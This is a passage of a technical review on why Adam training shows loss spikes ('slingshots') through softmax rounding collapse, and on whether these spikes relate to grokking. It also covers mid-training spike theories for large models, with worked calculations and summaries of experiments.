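With plain gradient descent at an ordinary learning rate, the growth would be too slow to notice. If K = 10, s = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, doubling takes about 73 billion steps. But when gradients almost vanish, Adam's effective learning rate approaches η/ε, which is 100,000 at the default ε. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling time of about 730 steps. This would explain why slingshots appear with Adam and not with SGD.

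The derivation assumes that examples of the same class have nearly identical features, that s changes slowly, and that gradients can move the features freely. The measurements still followed its main predictions. The average feature vector grew slowly until most training examples had collapsed, then rapidly, while the cosine similarity between W̄ and h̄ approached −1.

According to Liu and colleagues, the loss spikes when the margins of some examples fall back below the threshold. Inflation alone does not raise it. Examples near the boundary between classes have a larger s, so their features drift faster. Eventually, features vary about as much within a class as between classes. An update that separates the classes on average can then reduce the margin of an outlying example. When this margin falls below the threshold, the correct class's gradient jumps from zero to about 10⁻⁷.

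Adam is poorly prepared for this jump because its running averages still reflect the tiny gradients that came before. Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting step for a single weight, using a previous gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, a returning gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95:

m = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

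step = 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

The paper's formula has ε inside the square root, which would give a step of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The stated result requires Adam's usual form, which has ε outside the root.

In the trained network, updates to the last layer averaged about 10⁻⁵ before the spike. At the spike, they clustered sharply around +4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴. So many weights moved this far at once that the network's predictions became almost random.

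This match is weaker evidence than it seems. At these settings, Adam takes a step of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ whenever a gradient is much larger than both ε and the gradients before it, whatever caused the increase. The same calculation gives steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ before the spike, over twenty times the measured average. Setting β₂ = 0.999 provides a better test, because the calculation then gives a step of about 0.001 for a gradient at the rounding threshold but about 0.003 for a much larger one. Liu and colleagues report that the observed updates agreed with their calculation at this setting too, though they give no figures.

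After the spike, the average feature vector and the logits quickly shrank to their earlier sizes, while the weight norms stayed roughly the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that the weights had aligned with common patterns in the inputs, that this alignment had been amplifying the features from layer to layer, and that the large step disrupts it.

### Testing each link

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues changed only the precision of the loss. They kept the weights in float32 but converted the logits to float64 before computing the loss, and the slingshots disappeared. In float64, softmax collapse requires a margin of 36.7, which the runs did not reach.

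Higher precision restores the correct class's gradient and also makes the gradients sum to zero again. To focus on the sum's effect, Liu and colleagues subtracted the average logit gradient from every class's gradient. In the three-class example, this changes the float32 gradients from 0, 1.52 and 1.52 (in units of 10⁻⁸) to −1.02, 0.51 and 0.51. The slingshots again disappeared. This supports the drift explanation, but the correction also restores a third of the correct class's missing gradient, so it doesn't fully isolate the drift.

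Batch normalization does so more cleanly. When Liu and colleagues placed it directly before the last layer, it subtracted the average feature vector without changing the rounding error, and training settled at a loss of exactly zero, without spikes. Layer normalization made the slingshots start earlier. It rescales each example separately, so it can't remove a drift that all examples share. The position of batch normalization also mattered, since a VGG-11 with it only in the convolutional layers still had slingshots, as Thilak and colleagues had found.

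Another experiment tested whether the spike depends on Adam's adaptation. As soon as the training loss reached exactly zero, Liu and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000, to match Adam's largest effective rate. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as in the Adam run but never recovered. A huge effective step is therefore enough to cause the spike. Adaptation allows the loss to recover and the cycle to repeat, because Adam's denominator grows when large gradients return, making its steps small again.

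The rounding error can also involve numbers that are too small for the format to represent, rather than too small to change a sum. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, a 2026 paper on resistance to adversarial attacks, distinguishes these two forms of collapse. Liu and colleagues limited the differences between logits to 100, which keeps every exponential within float32's range. The spikes continued, which ruled out unrepresentably small numbers as the cause of slingshots.

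ResNet-18 was the only network Liu and colleagues tested that had no slingshots. All 20 CIFAR-10 runs with four other architectures had them. In the ResNet, s kept falling quickly, whereas in the others it fell slowly or stalled. The vectors grow exponentially only if s stays roughly constant. If s falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, they grow only as a power of t. The quick fall of s could therefore explain why the ResNet had no slingshots. This explanation fits the theory, but Liu and colleagues did not test it by slowing the fall of s in a ResNet.

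Ordinary training rarely produces visible slingshots. Weight decay limits the margins, and with small batches the examples seldom all collapse at the same time. In a VGG-11 trained with batches of 256, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps. The rest still produced gradients, which kept Adam's effective learning rate from rising sharply. This prevented a spike, but the average feature vector and the logits grew rapidly.

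### A cross-entropy without the rounding error

In October 2026, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the error without using a more precise format. The standard code computes the correct class's gradient as 1/(1 + s) − 1, which loses s when it forms the sum. The corrected version uses an equivalent expression:

−s/(1 + s)

Here s also appears in the numerator, where it isn't rounded away. Even if the denominator rounds to exactly 1, the result is −s, which is almost correct. For the loss itself, the code uses the standard function log1p, which computes log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny. In the three-class example, the correct class regains its gradient of −3.05 × 10⁻⁸, and the gradients sum to zero.

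Barron and colleagues compared the two versions on addition modulo 31, using a one-layer transformer, AdamW and strong weight decay. When they varied the precision of the logits, the standard version failed at a different margin for each precision, as the rounding explanation predicts.

| Format | Significant digits (binary) | Margin at which collapse starts | Training with standard cross-entropy |
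|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | stalls at this margin |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | spikes repeatedly |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | smooth at ε = 10⁻⁸, but breaks down at ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |

The corrected version passed all three margins smoothly. This is stronger evidence than the original float64 test because extra precision only moves the problem to a larger margin. When a smaller ε let the margin reach the float64 threshold, float64 training broke down too.

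Weight decay explains why ε determines how far the margin grows. Training settles when AdamW's gradient updates, which increase the weights, balance weight decay, which shrinks them. AdamW's rescaling keeps these updates large until the gradient becomes small compared with ε. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−margin), so the balance comes at a margin of about log(1/ε). This is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸, just above float32's threshold, and 16.1 for ε = 10⁻⁷, just below it, where Barron and colleagues expect no spikes. Without weight decay the margin keeps growing, so a larger ε must prevent slingshots in another way. Liu and colleagues point to the lower limit it sets on how high the effective learning rate can go. The effect of ε therefore doesn't distinguish the numerical explanation from the curvature hypothesis, since both predict it.

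Barron and colleagues also explain the gradient's return a little differently, saying that either weight decay or the remaining wrong-class updates can pull examples back below the threshold. Numerical feature inflation may therefore be only one way the spike can arise.

They also found a weakness in the zero-sum correction of Liu and colleagues. When ε was very small, this correction eliminated the slingshots, but margins stalled near 19 because it gives the correct class only 1/K of the gradient it should have. Maaz found that the published code for the corrected cross-entropy returned invalid gradients for some extreme logits and for the masked entries that language models use in attention. Barron and colleagues have since fixed the code, and say that the version used in their experiments never had this fault.

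### Why slingshots differ from the edge of stability

At the edge of stability, the loss oscillates because the curvature is too high for the learning rate. Liu and colleagues argue that this can't cause slingshots because the curvature of cross-entropy loss vanishes as the network becomes certain of the correct answers. For two classes, the curvature with respect to the difference between the logits is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class, and this approaches zero as q approaches 1.

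That argument is incomplete for Adam, whose stability limit also falls when gradients vanish. The effective learning rate then becomes very large, so even a tiny curvature may exceed the limit, as in Thilak and colleagues' parabola. Raising the numerical precision is a better way to tell the two instabilities apart, because it removes the rounding error but hardly changes the true curvature.

Liu and colleagues compared float32 and float64 training on a network with hidden layers only 20 neurons wide. The loss spiked both early and late in training with float32, but only early with float64. The early spikes occurred while the sharpness was still high, which is consistent with the edge of stability.

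Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the wrong classes. The best margin is then log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, which is far below float32's threshold. With label smoothing, the slingshots disappeared, as expected, but other spikes appeared that did not depend on numerical precision. The curvature doesn't vanish because the smoothed targets keep the network's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues attribute the new spikes to the edge of stability.

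Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ and found that smaller ones made slingshots more likely, although one might expect the opposite from a stability limit. They suggest that larger steps keep training away from sharp minima, but they did not test this.

### What remains of the original explanation

Thilak and colleagues were right that vanishing gradients and a small ε let Adam turn a weak signal into a very large step. But later experiments contradict their claim that rising curvature triggers the spikes. Computing the loss more precisely stopped the spikes, which should not have happened if rising curvature were enough to cause them.

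Some of their observations still need explaining. They saw slingshots even with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, which removes the memory of past gradients that Liu and colleagues' estimate relies on. Without that memory, Adam's step is ηg/(|g| + ε), which still grows when a gradient rises from below ε to above it. For the two gradients in the estimate and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step grows from 0.23η to 0.92η, but nobody has shown that a fourfold increase is enough to cause a spike. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the experiments on deep linear networks.

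Similar spikes can occur without any rounding error. The LessWrong post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes a small network trained with AdamW and hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every example is correct by a sufficient margin. The gradient is then zero too, so both of AdamW's running averages decay, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until an example loses its margin and the gradient returns. At the default settings, the first step after that can be about 3.2 times the learning rate, and it pushes the weights back toward a larger norm. Resetting the optimizer's averages just before a spike made it much smaller. The author found no such spikes with plain Adam or without weight decay, although Liu and colleagues did find slingshots in that setting. The author suggests that several instabilities may look alike in the loss curve. In both mechanisms, a long period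 of vanishing gradients ends suddenly, and softmax collapse is one way to produce such a period.

Thilak and colleagues also tried to measure how far a slingshot moves the weights. In runs with slingshots, the weights before the last layer turned further from their initial direction than in runs where a larger ε prevented slingshots. But this distance doesn't show whether a loss barrier separates the two networks, and changing ε alters the steps throughout training.

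The numerical explanation allows a cleaner sibling test, in which one copy computes its loss in float32 and the other in float64. Using float64 would prevent the spike without lowering the learning rate. The copies would have to branch before softmax collapse begins, because switching to float64 later would restore the missing gradients all at once. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Barron and colleagues measured the loss barrier between such copies.

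## Do slingshots carry a network from memorizing to generalizing?

Slingshots drew attention because they seemed to cause grokking, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. For example, a network learning addition modulo 97 receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. A typical experiment trains the network on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and tests it on the rest.

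A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing each answer, which doesn't help with the test pairs, or by learning a method that works for every pair. In Thilak and colleagues' modular division run, test accuracy began to improve only after about 100,000 steps. If a loss barrier separates memorizing solutions from generalizing ones, a slingshot's loss spike might carry the network across it, raising test accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

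### Slingshots and grokking often occur together

Thilak and colleagues trained networks on modular division using Adam without weight decay, and varied the optimizer's constant ε. Smaller values made slingshots more frequent and grokking earlier. No network grokked without slingshots. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps. The network trained with SGD also showed no sign of generalizing after 1.5 million steps.

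Thilak and colleagues suggest that slingshots help the network generalize by moving the weights before the last layer. These weights turned further from their initial direction in the runs with slingshots.

Liu and colleagues found a closer match in time between loss spikes and gains in test accuracy. In their modular division run, test accuracy rose in jumps, one at each loss spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They interpret the spikes as perturbations that push the network out of a low-loss state, so that training resumes "in a different region of the loss landscape." That would be a basin hop if a barrier separated the two regions. But their evidence is the timing of the accuracy gains, which would be the same if the spike had moved the network along a connected valley.

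The association is weaker on images. Thilak and colleagues trained vision transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot, though with some settings it came before. Checkpoints after a slingshot have had more training, so we would expect some of them to be better even without the slingshot.

### A larger ε also slows learning

Raising ε prevents slingshots, but it also shrinks Adam's steps once the gradients are small. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, Adam's step is about η × 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + ε), which is 0.91η at ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.0099η at ε = 10⁻⁵. At the larger ε, 500,000 steps move the weight about as far as 5,400 steps at the smaller one. This comparison is rough, because gradients would shrink more slowly in the slower run. But the default run needed about 100,000 steps before it began to generalize, so at ε =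 10⁻⁵ the weights may not have moved far enough for the network to generalize.

The same problem affects the measurement of how far the weights moved and the comparison with SGD, whose steps shrink along with the gradients. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, is a more direct way to make the spikes smaller. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that with clipping, the spikes shrank and the network still generalized, but more slowly. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. The slowdown could mean that large spikes help generalization, or only that clipping slows training by shortening the steps. Because the spikes were still visible, the experiment doesn't show whether the network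 would have generalized without them.

### Slingshots without grokking, and grokking without slingshots

Some of the runs Thilak and colleagues reported had slingshots but never grokked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, produced this outcome by changing only which pairs the network trained on. They used addition modulo 97 and split the pairs evenly between training and test sets, but always kept (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set. The slingshot spikes still occurred, but test accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds.

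The new split gives the network less information about the test pairs. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a training pair also reveals the answer to its mirror image. A random half of the pairs includes at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums of two different numbers, compared with only 50% when mirror images are kept together. Tian and colleagues found that grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of mirror images kept together from 100% toward 70%. A slingshot therefore can't make a network generalize if the training data contain too little information about the test pairs.

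Grokking can also happen without slingshots when the optimizer uses weight decay. Barron and colleagues trained networks on addition using either the corrected cross-entropy or the standard loss computed in float64 at the default ε. Both kinds of network reached 100% test accuracy without slingshots. Thilak and colleagues had already noticed that networks can generalize well without them. When they rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length, a network trained on modular division still generalized late, and with a suitable setting its training remained stable.

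Liu and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both note that several groups have also observed grokking with squared-error loss and no regularization. Squared error involves no softmax, so the rounding error behind slingshots can't arise. It also penalizes logits that overshoot their targets, so a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling them up. However, Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in these settings.

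None of this contradicts Thilak and colleagues' narrower claim, which was about training without explicit regularization. They used cross-entropy, and slingshots might still be necessary for grokking under those conditions.

### Preventing softmax collapse allows grokking

Prieto and colleagues tested whether softmax collapse, in which the correct class's gradient rounds to zero, prevents grokking without weight decay. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy never improved when they used 40% of the pairs as training data. With more training data, it began to rise but stopped when collapse had removed the correct-class gradients for many examples. Computing the softmax in float64 delayed both the collapse and the plateau in test accuracy. As a control, they deliberately set the correct class's gradient to zero, which stopped generalization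 in much the same way.

They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Each class's probability is its value of s divided by the sum over all classes. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the first class gets a probability of 0.98. In float32, ordinary softmax gives it exactly 1. With this replacement for softmax, called StableMax, the same network grokked with 40% of the pairs and no weight decay. The norm of its weights grew substantially as it grokked, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

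In another intervention, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that points along the weights themselves, because following it mostly scales up the logits:

∇⊥L = ∇L − [(θ · ∇L)/(θ · θ)] θ

For weights (3, 4) and a gradient of (−2, −1), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the weights leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to them. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

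These results suggest another explanation for why test accuracy rises at slingshots. Softmax collapse stalls learning, and a spike brings the margins back below the rounding threshold, so the missing gradients return and learning resumes. Prieto and colleagues similarly suggest that slingshots may prevent complete softmax collapse. Test accuracy would then improve in steps, as Liu and colleagues observed, even if the network crossed no barrier. The explanation also fits the observation that the network's features change mostly around the spikes, because the gradients between spikes would be too small to change them much.

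If a spike mainly restarts learning, a network that never stalls should do at least as well without one. But if a network needs a spike to cross a barrier, preventing the spike should leave it stuck.

### The same training with and without the spike

Barron and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 by training small networks to compute a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay and with ε = 10⁻¹⁶. One version used standard cross-entropy in float32 and the other used their corrected cross-entropy. Test accuracy was about the same in both until around step 1,250, when the margin reached the rounding threshold. The standard version then had a loss spike, and its test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. The corrected version had no spike and later reached 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%.

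This is the closest published experiment to a sibling test of a slingshot. It shows that a spike can change what a network computes, in this case for the worse. But the standard version still has the rounding error after its spike, so any difference that remains much later could come from stalled learning as well as the spike. The tiny ε also lets Adam's effective learning rate rise much higher than usual, which may have made the spike unusually destructive.

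Slingshots were also harmful, though less so, in ordinary grokking with weight decay. On addition modulo 31 at the default ε, networks trained with standard cross-entropy averaged 94% test accuracy, while those trained with the corrected version averaged 100% and generalized sooner on all five random seeds.

Barron and colleagues suggest why Thilak and colleagues saw a benefit instead. Their transformers normalized the features before the last layer, so growth in the earlier weights did not change the logits. It did reduce the angle by which each step turned the weights, because Adam's step size doesn't grow with the weights. A spike that inflates the weights would then act like an accidental cut in the learning rate. This explanation doesn't require a barrier either, but Barron and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of earlier results and did not test it on a network with this normalization.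 A direct test would be to repeat the original modular division run with the corrected loss and check whether the network still generalizes.

### The generalizing method develops gradually

A network may have been changing for a long time before its test accuracy suddenly rises, so the rise isn't necessarily a jump between solutions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, then tracked that method through training. They trained the network on 30% of the possible input pairs, using AdamW with strong weight decay.

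The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, it computes the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, then combines them using the trigonometric formulas for sums of angles. Each candidate answer c gets a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 when c is the correct answer. At k = 14, an answer that is too high by one still scores 0.71, which is close to 1. The network therefore adds up the scores at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the same wrong answer's average score across all five is about −0.39.

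Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final network used, so they could measure how far the method had developed at earlier checkpoints. To compute the "restricted loss," they kept only the parts of the logits that belong to this method. To compute the "excluded loss," they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network can still do by memorizing.

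| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network relied less on memorization and more on the general method, while its training loss stayed flat. Test accuracy rose only later, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. So in this run, the network moved from one solution to the other without passing through a region of high training loss. This may not hold for training without weight decay, where slingshots are most common and where Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok at all.

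### Is there a barrier to cross?

A flat training loss along the path the network took from memorizing to generalizing shows that it can get there without a jump, but not that the loss is flat along the straight line between the two states. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes earlier work that reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many network states exist at each level of training loss and test accuracy. That work found that the generalizing states were accessible from the memorizing ones and more numerous. It attributed the delay in grokking to weak gradients, which make the weights move slowly once the training loss is low.

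Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, did measure straight-line barriers, though between different pairs of networks. They took networks that had fitted their training data but not yet generalized, branched each run at many points, and changed the weight decay for 500 epochs in each branch before restoring it. They then took the weights of each branch and of the unchanged run from when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the line between them. The experiment covered nearly 240,000 branches from 70 runs on three small tasks.

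The early changes often left a barrier between the branch and the original run, but the later ones left almost none. In one run on a parity task, the barrier dropped rapidly for changes made around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance and about 4,000 epochs before it reached 95%, at about epoch 9,600. Later changes in weight decay still affected when the network generalized, but no longer affected which basin it generalized in. On modular addition, the barriers were low even earlier.

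This suggests that a network can be settled in one generalizing basin long before its test accuracy starts to improve. A late slingshot might then affect only when the network generalizes. But a brief change in weight decay is a much smaller disturbance than a spike that makes the predictions nearly random, so the spike might still move a network out of a basin that the weight decay change did not. For two of the tasks, Lin and Wang also selected runs with a long plateau and a single sharp rise in test accuracy. On the parity task, only 105 of 1,000 runs met their criteria.

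Tian and colleagues found low-loss paths between separately trained networks that had grokked addition modulo 97. The paths were not straight, but along them the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Because the paths connected only generalizing networks, they don't show what lies between a memorizing network and a generalizing one.

Nobody appears to have published either an interpolation across a slingshot or an analysis of how the network's internal method changes during one. Both could be done on modular addition, where slingshots occur and the generalizing method is known. An experimenter could save one checkpoint shortly before a spike and another after the loss has settled, then measure the training loss along the line between them. Training loss is a better measure than test loss here because the memorizing network's test loss is already high. Tracking the restricted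 and excluded losses through the spike would show whether the generalizing method appears abruptly or had already begun to form.

A barrier between those two checkpoints would not prove that the network needed the spike to generalize. Testing that would also require a sibling run without the rounding error. If the sibling generalized smoothly and ended with no barrier between it and the network that spiked, the slingshot would have changed when the network generalized but not which basin it ended up in.

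## Why do loss spikes occur in the middle of training with Adam?

Slingshots depend on a network fitting its training data almost perfectly. Large language models seldom do this, but their loss can still spike while much of the training data is still unseen. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues trace many of these spikes to the denominator of Adam's step. In their account, gradients can trigger a spike just by staying well below their recent size for a while, without vanishing.

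### How Adam's step grows while η stays fixed

Adam divides each update by essentially √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. While the current gradient is small compared with √v, it adds almost nothing to the average, so each step multiplies v by about β₂. With β₂ = 0.999, a thousand such steps reduce v to 37% of its earlier value, which raises the effective learning rate, η/√v, by 65%.

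A higher effective rate lowers the curvature at which training stays stable. To find the limit, Bai and colleagues combine Adam's two running averages with the Hessian H. Apart from a correction that matters only early in training, their "preconditioned Hessian" is

Ĥ = [(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)] · diag(1/(√v̂ + ε)) · H

The diagonal matrix divides each row of H by the denominator that Adam uses for that weight. The factor in front comes from momentum and equals 1/19 at β₁ = 0.9. Training is stable while the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ is below 2/η. Gradient descent has a similar limit, but with Adam the eigenvalue can rise even while the curvature of the loss stays the same.

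A parabola isolates the effect because its curvature is constant. On L = θ²/2, gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. With Adam at far smaller learning rates, the loss fell steadily and then spiked, always when the effective rate η/√v̂ had reached about 38, or 2 × 19. In a run with β₂ = 0.99, the eigenvalue passed the limit at step 782 and the gradient began to grow, but it was still so small compared with √v that v kept shrinking until step 845. If v shrinks by 1% per step, the effective rate rises about 37% past its limit in those 63 steps. Eventually the gradient became large enough to raise v, and the loss came back down.

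When Bai and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, Adam's second-moment estimate v tracked the squared gradient closely, and the loss oscillated without spiking. Rounding error did not cause the spikes, since the loss fell smoothly to about 10⁻³⁰⁰ when ε was large enough to keep training below the stability limit.

A parabola has only one minimum, so this model can explain how a spike starts but not where a network with many minima would end up.

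### Predicting a spike

In larger networks, the loss often keeps falling for a while after the eigenvalue passes 2/η. Litman's formula implies that a step of gradient descent raises the loss only if the average curvature along the step exceeds 2/η. For a short step, this average is about gᵀHg/|g|², where g is the gradient. Suppose 2/η is 200 and the network has curvature 250 in one direction and 10 in all the others. The loss then rises only when at least 79% of the squared gradient lies along the sharp direction. An oscillation that starts small takes time to reach that share.

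Bai and colleagues replace H with Ĥ to get a predictor for Adam:

λ_grad = gᵀĤg/|g|²

It takes little compute because it needs only the product of the Hessian with a single vector, not the full Hessian. But for Adam it is an analogy rather than an exact condition, because Adam doesn't step along the gradient.

The predictor worked well in small networks. In one that fitted a function of 50 variables, the largest eigenvalue passed the limit at step 179, but the loss did not spike until step 184, when λ_grad also passed the limit. In another, the largest eigenvalue was above the limit ten times and the loss spiked seven times, always with λ_grad above the limit.

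Bai and colleagues next tested an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 synthetic reasoning sequences. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the size of v for the embeddings and for part of the attention layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. Batch noise often pushed λ_grad over the limit briefly without a spike, so they required it to stay there for three consecutive steps. This rule identified all seven spikes with no false alarms, but they devised it on the same run, so the result is not an independent test.

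They also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With β₂ = 0.999, the loss spiked several times. They examined one spike closely, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, and found that gradients shrank in some layers and λ_grad then rose above the limit, as expected. Lowering β₂ to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes rarer. This supports the mechanism at a more realistic scale, but it doesn't show that every spike in the run had the same cause, since they examined only one in detail.

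### Why a lower β₂ helps

Lowering β₂ helps because v recovers faster when gradients grow, even though it also shrinks faster when they are small. Suppose the gradient suddenly grows to ten times √v. With β₂ = 0.999, the next value of v is about 1.1 times the old one, and the effective learning rate falls by less than 5%. With β₂ = 0.9, v becomes 10.9 times as large and the effective learning rate falls by 70%.

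A lower β₂ also limits how far a weight can move at once. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, proved that, after the first part of training, a single Adam step cannot move a weight further than

η(1 − β₁) / √[(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)]

With β₁ = 0.9, the largest possible Adam update to a parameter is 7.27η at β₂ = 0.999, 1.16η at 0.95 and exactly η at 0.9. Reaching the maximum at β₂ = 0.999 requires gradients that keep the same sign and grow by 11% per step, as they might early in a spike.

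*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) had already linked loss spikes to an outdated denominator. It traced them to the layer that first processes image patches, where v had fallen far behind the squared gradients. Lowering β₂ avoided the spikes in that study too. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* extends the theory to losses that grow faster than a parabola and relates the onset of spikes to the memory lengths of Adam's two averages, roughly 10 steps for β₁ = 0.9 and 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999.

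Changing β₂ may also change which region training reaches. When training exceeds Adam's stability limit, it can become stable again if either the curvature falls or v rises. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, summarize experiments by Cohen and others that compared large and small values of β₂. With a large β₂, the curvature tended to fall, and the loss spiked as it fell. With a small β₂, v adjusted instead, the loss did not spike, and the curvature gradually increased throughout training. A run with spikes may therefore end in a flatter region than a run without them. Both regions could still belong to a single connected valley, and the difference comes from β₂, which affects every step, not only those during a spike.

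Ziming Liu's blog post *Optimization 4* (2026) follows the weights through such spikes in a model with only two weights, a and w:

f(x) = a[σ(wx) + σ(−wx)], where σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The task is to fit x² for x between −1 and 1. When w is small, f(x) is close to aw²x²/2, so the low-loss valley runs along aw² = 2. The fit improves as w shrinks and a grows, but the curvature across the valley increases with a. With Adam at β₂ = 0.999, the loss spiked about every 250 steps. v shrinks by 22% over 250 steps, so Ziming Liu suggests that each spike raises v by some factor and the next comes once that increase has decayed. During a spike, the weights sometimes moved a short way back along the valley before going forward again. In this model, the oversized steps delay progress through the valley but don't move the weights to a different one.

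A larger β₂ made these spikes less frequent. This need not contradict Bai and colleagues, because the frequency and size of spikes can change in opposite directions. In one of their small networks, a larger β₂ gave more pronounced spikes, while a smaller one gave closely spaced oscillations.

### Four kinds of aftermath

Bai and colleagues studied how spikes affect a network's predictions by training transformers to find marked items in short sequences. They used 1,800 sequences for training and 200 for testing, and computed each gradient on the full training set. They sorted the spikes into four kinds.

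| Kind | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | both losses falling | both resume their fall |
| Benign | training loss very low, test loss high | test loss drops quickly |
| Malignant | both losses low | training loss keeps falling, test loss levels off |
| Catastrophic | both losses low | neither recovers |

λ_grad exceeded 2/η before all four kinds. The condition that starts a spike therefore doesn't determine how it ends, and Bai and colleagues leave open what does.

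The labels also imply more about cause than the experiment can support. A test loss that drops after a spike might have dropped without it, as in grokking, and one that levels off might have done so anyway. Without sibling runs that avoided the spike, the benign and malignant cases show only that the network's performance on new data changed at about that time. Catastrophic spikes are clearer, because a network whose loss never recovers has not returned to its earlier solution, though it hasn't necessarily reached another good one.

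### Early layers that stop moving

In an earlier theory from Meta AI, instability begins when gradients become so small that part of the network nearly stops changing. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) studied language models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The largest had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had milder instabilities, and the two smaller ones had no explosive spikes. Several layers of the largest model had gradient norms well below Adam's ε of 10⁻⁸.

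When ε is much larger than √v, a weight hardly moves, as in the grokking runs with a large ε. Successive gradients become nearly identical because the layer barely changes and a very large batch averages out most of the noise. The ratio m/√v is then close to +1 or −1 for most weights in the layer, but ε keeps the actual steps small.

Other layers keep learning in the meantime. Eventually a batch produces a gradient above ε in the nearly frozen layer, and many of that layer's weights take almost full-sized steps at once. Molybog and colleagues argue that the combined step is largely unrelated to the direction of steepest descent. The loss rises, the next gradient is larger still, and the chain reaction continues until the gradients vary so much from step to step that they are no longer correlated.

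Some of their measurements fit this sequence. Gradients in the early layers grew one step before the loss did, and the two-peaked distribution of steps appeared only in the larger models. The argument that correlated gradients make training diverge is weaker, because it treats the Hessian as a random matrix. The theory also doesn't explain why most spikes recovered within about a dozen steps while others left the loss at a higher level. Molybog and colleagues suspect that the early layers' features changed more in the second case. If so, the network would have to relearn those features, possibly in a different form. They did not compare the features before and after the spikes.

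The constant ε could help distinguish this mechanism from the one Bai and colleagues describe. Raising ε caps the effective learning rate, and in one of their small networks, raising it to 0.1 at the onset of a spike removed the spike. In the Meta theory, a large ε is part of the problem because it freezes the layer. Consistent with that concern, Wortsman and colleagues found that lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a very high learning rate, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the model diverge. Whether raising or lowering ε helps therefore seems to depend on how ε compares with the gradients.

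### Growing attention logits

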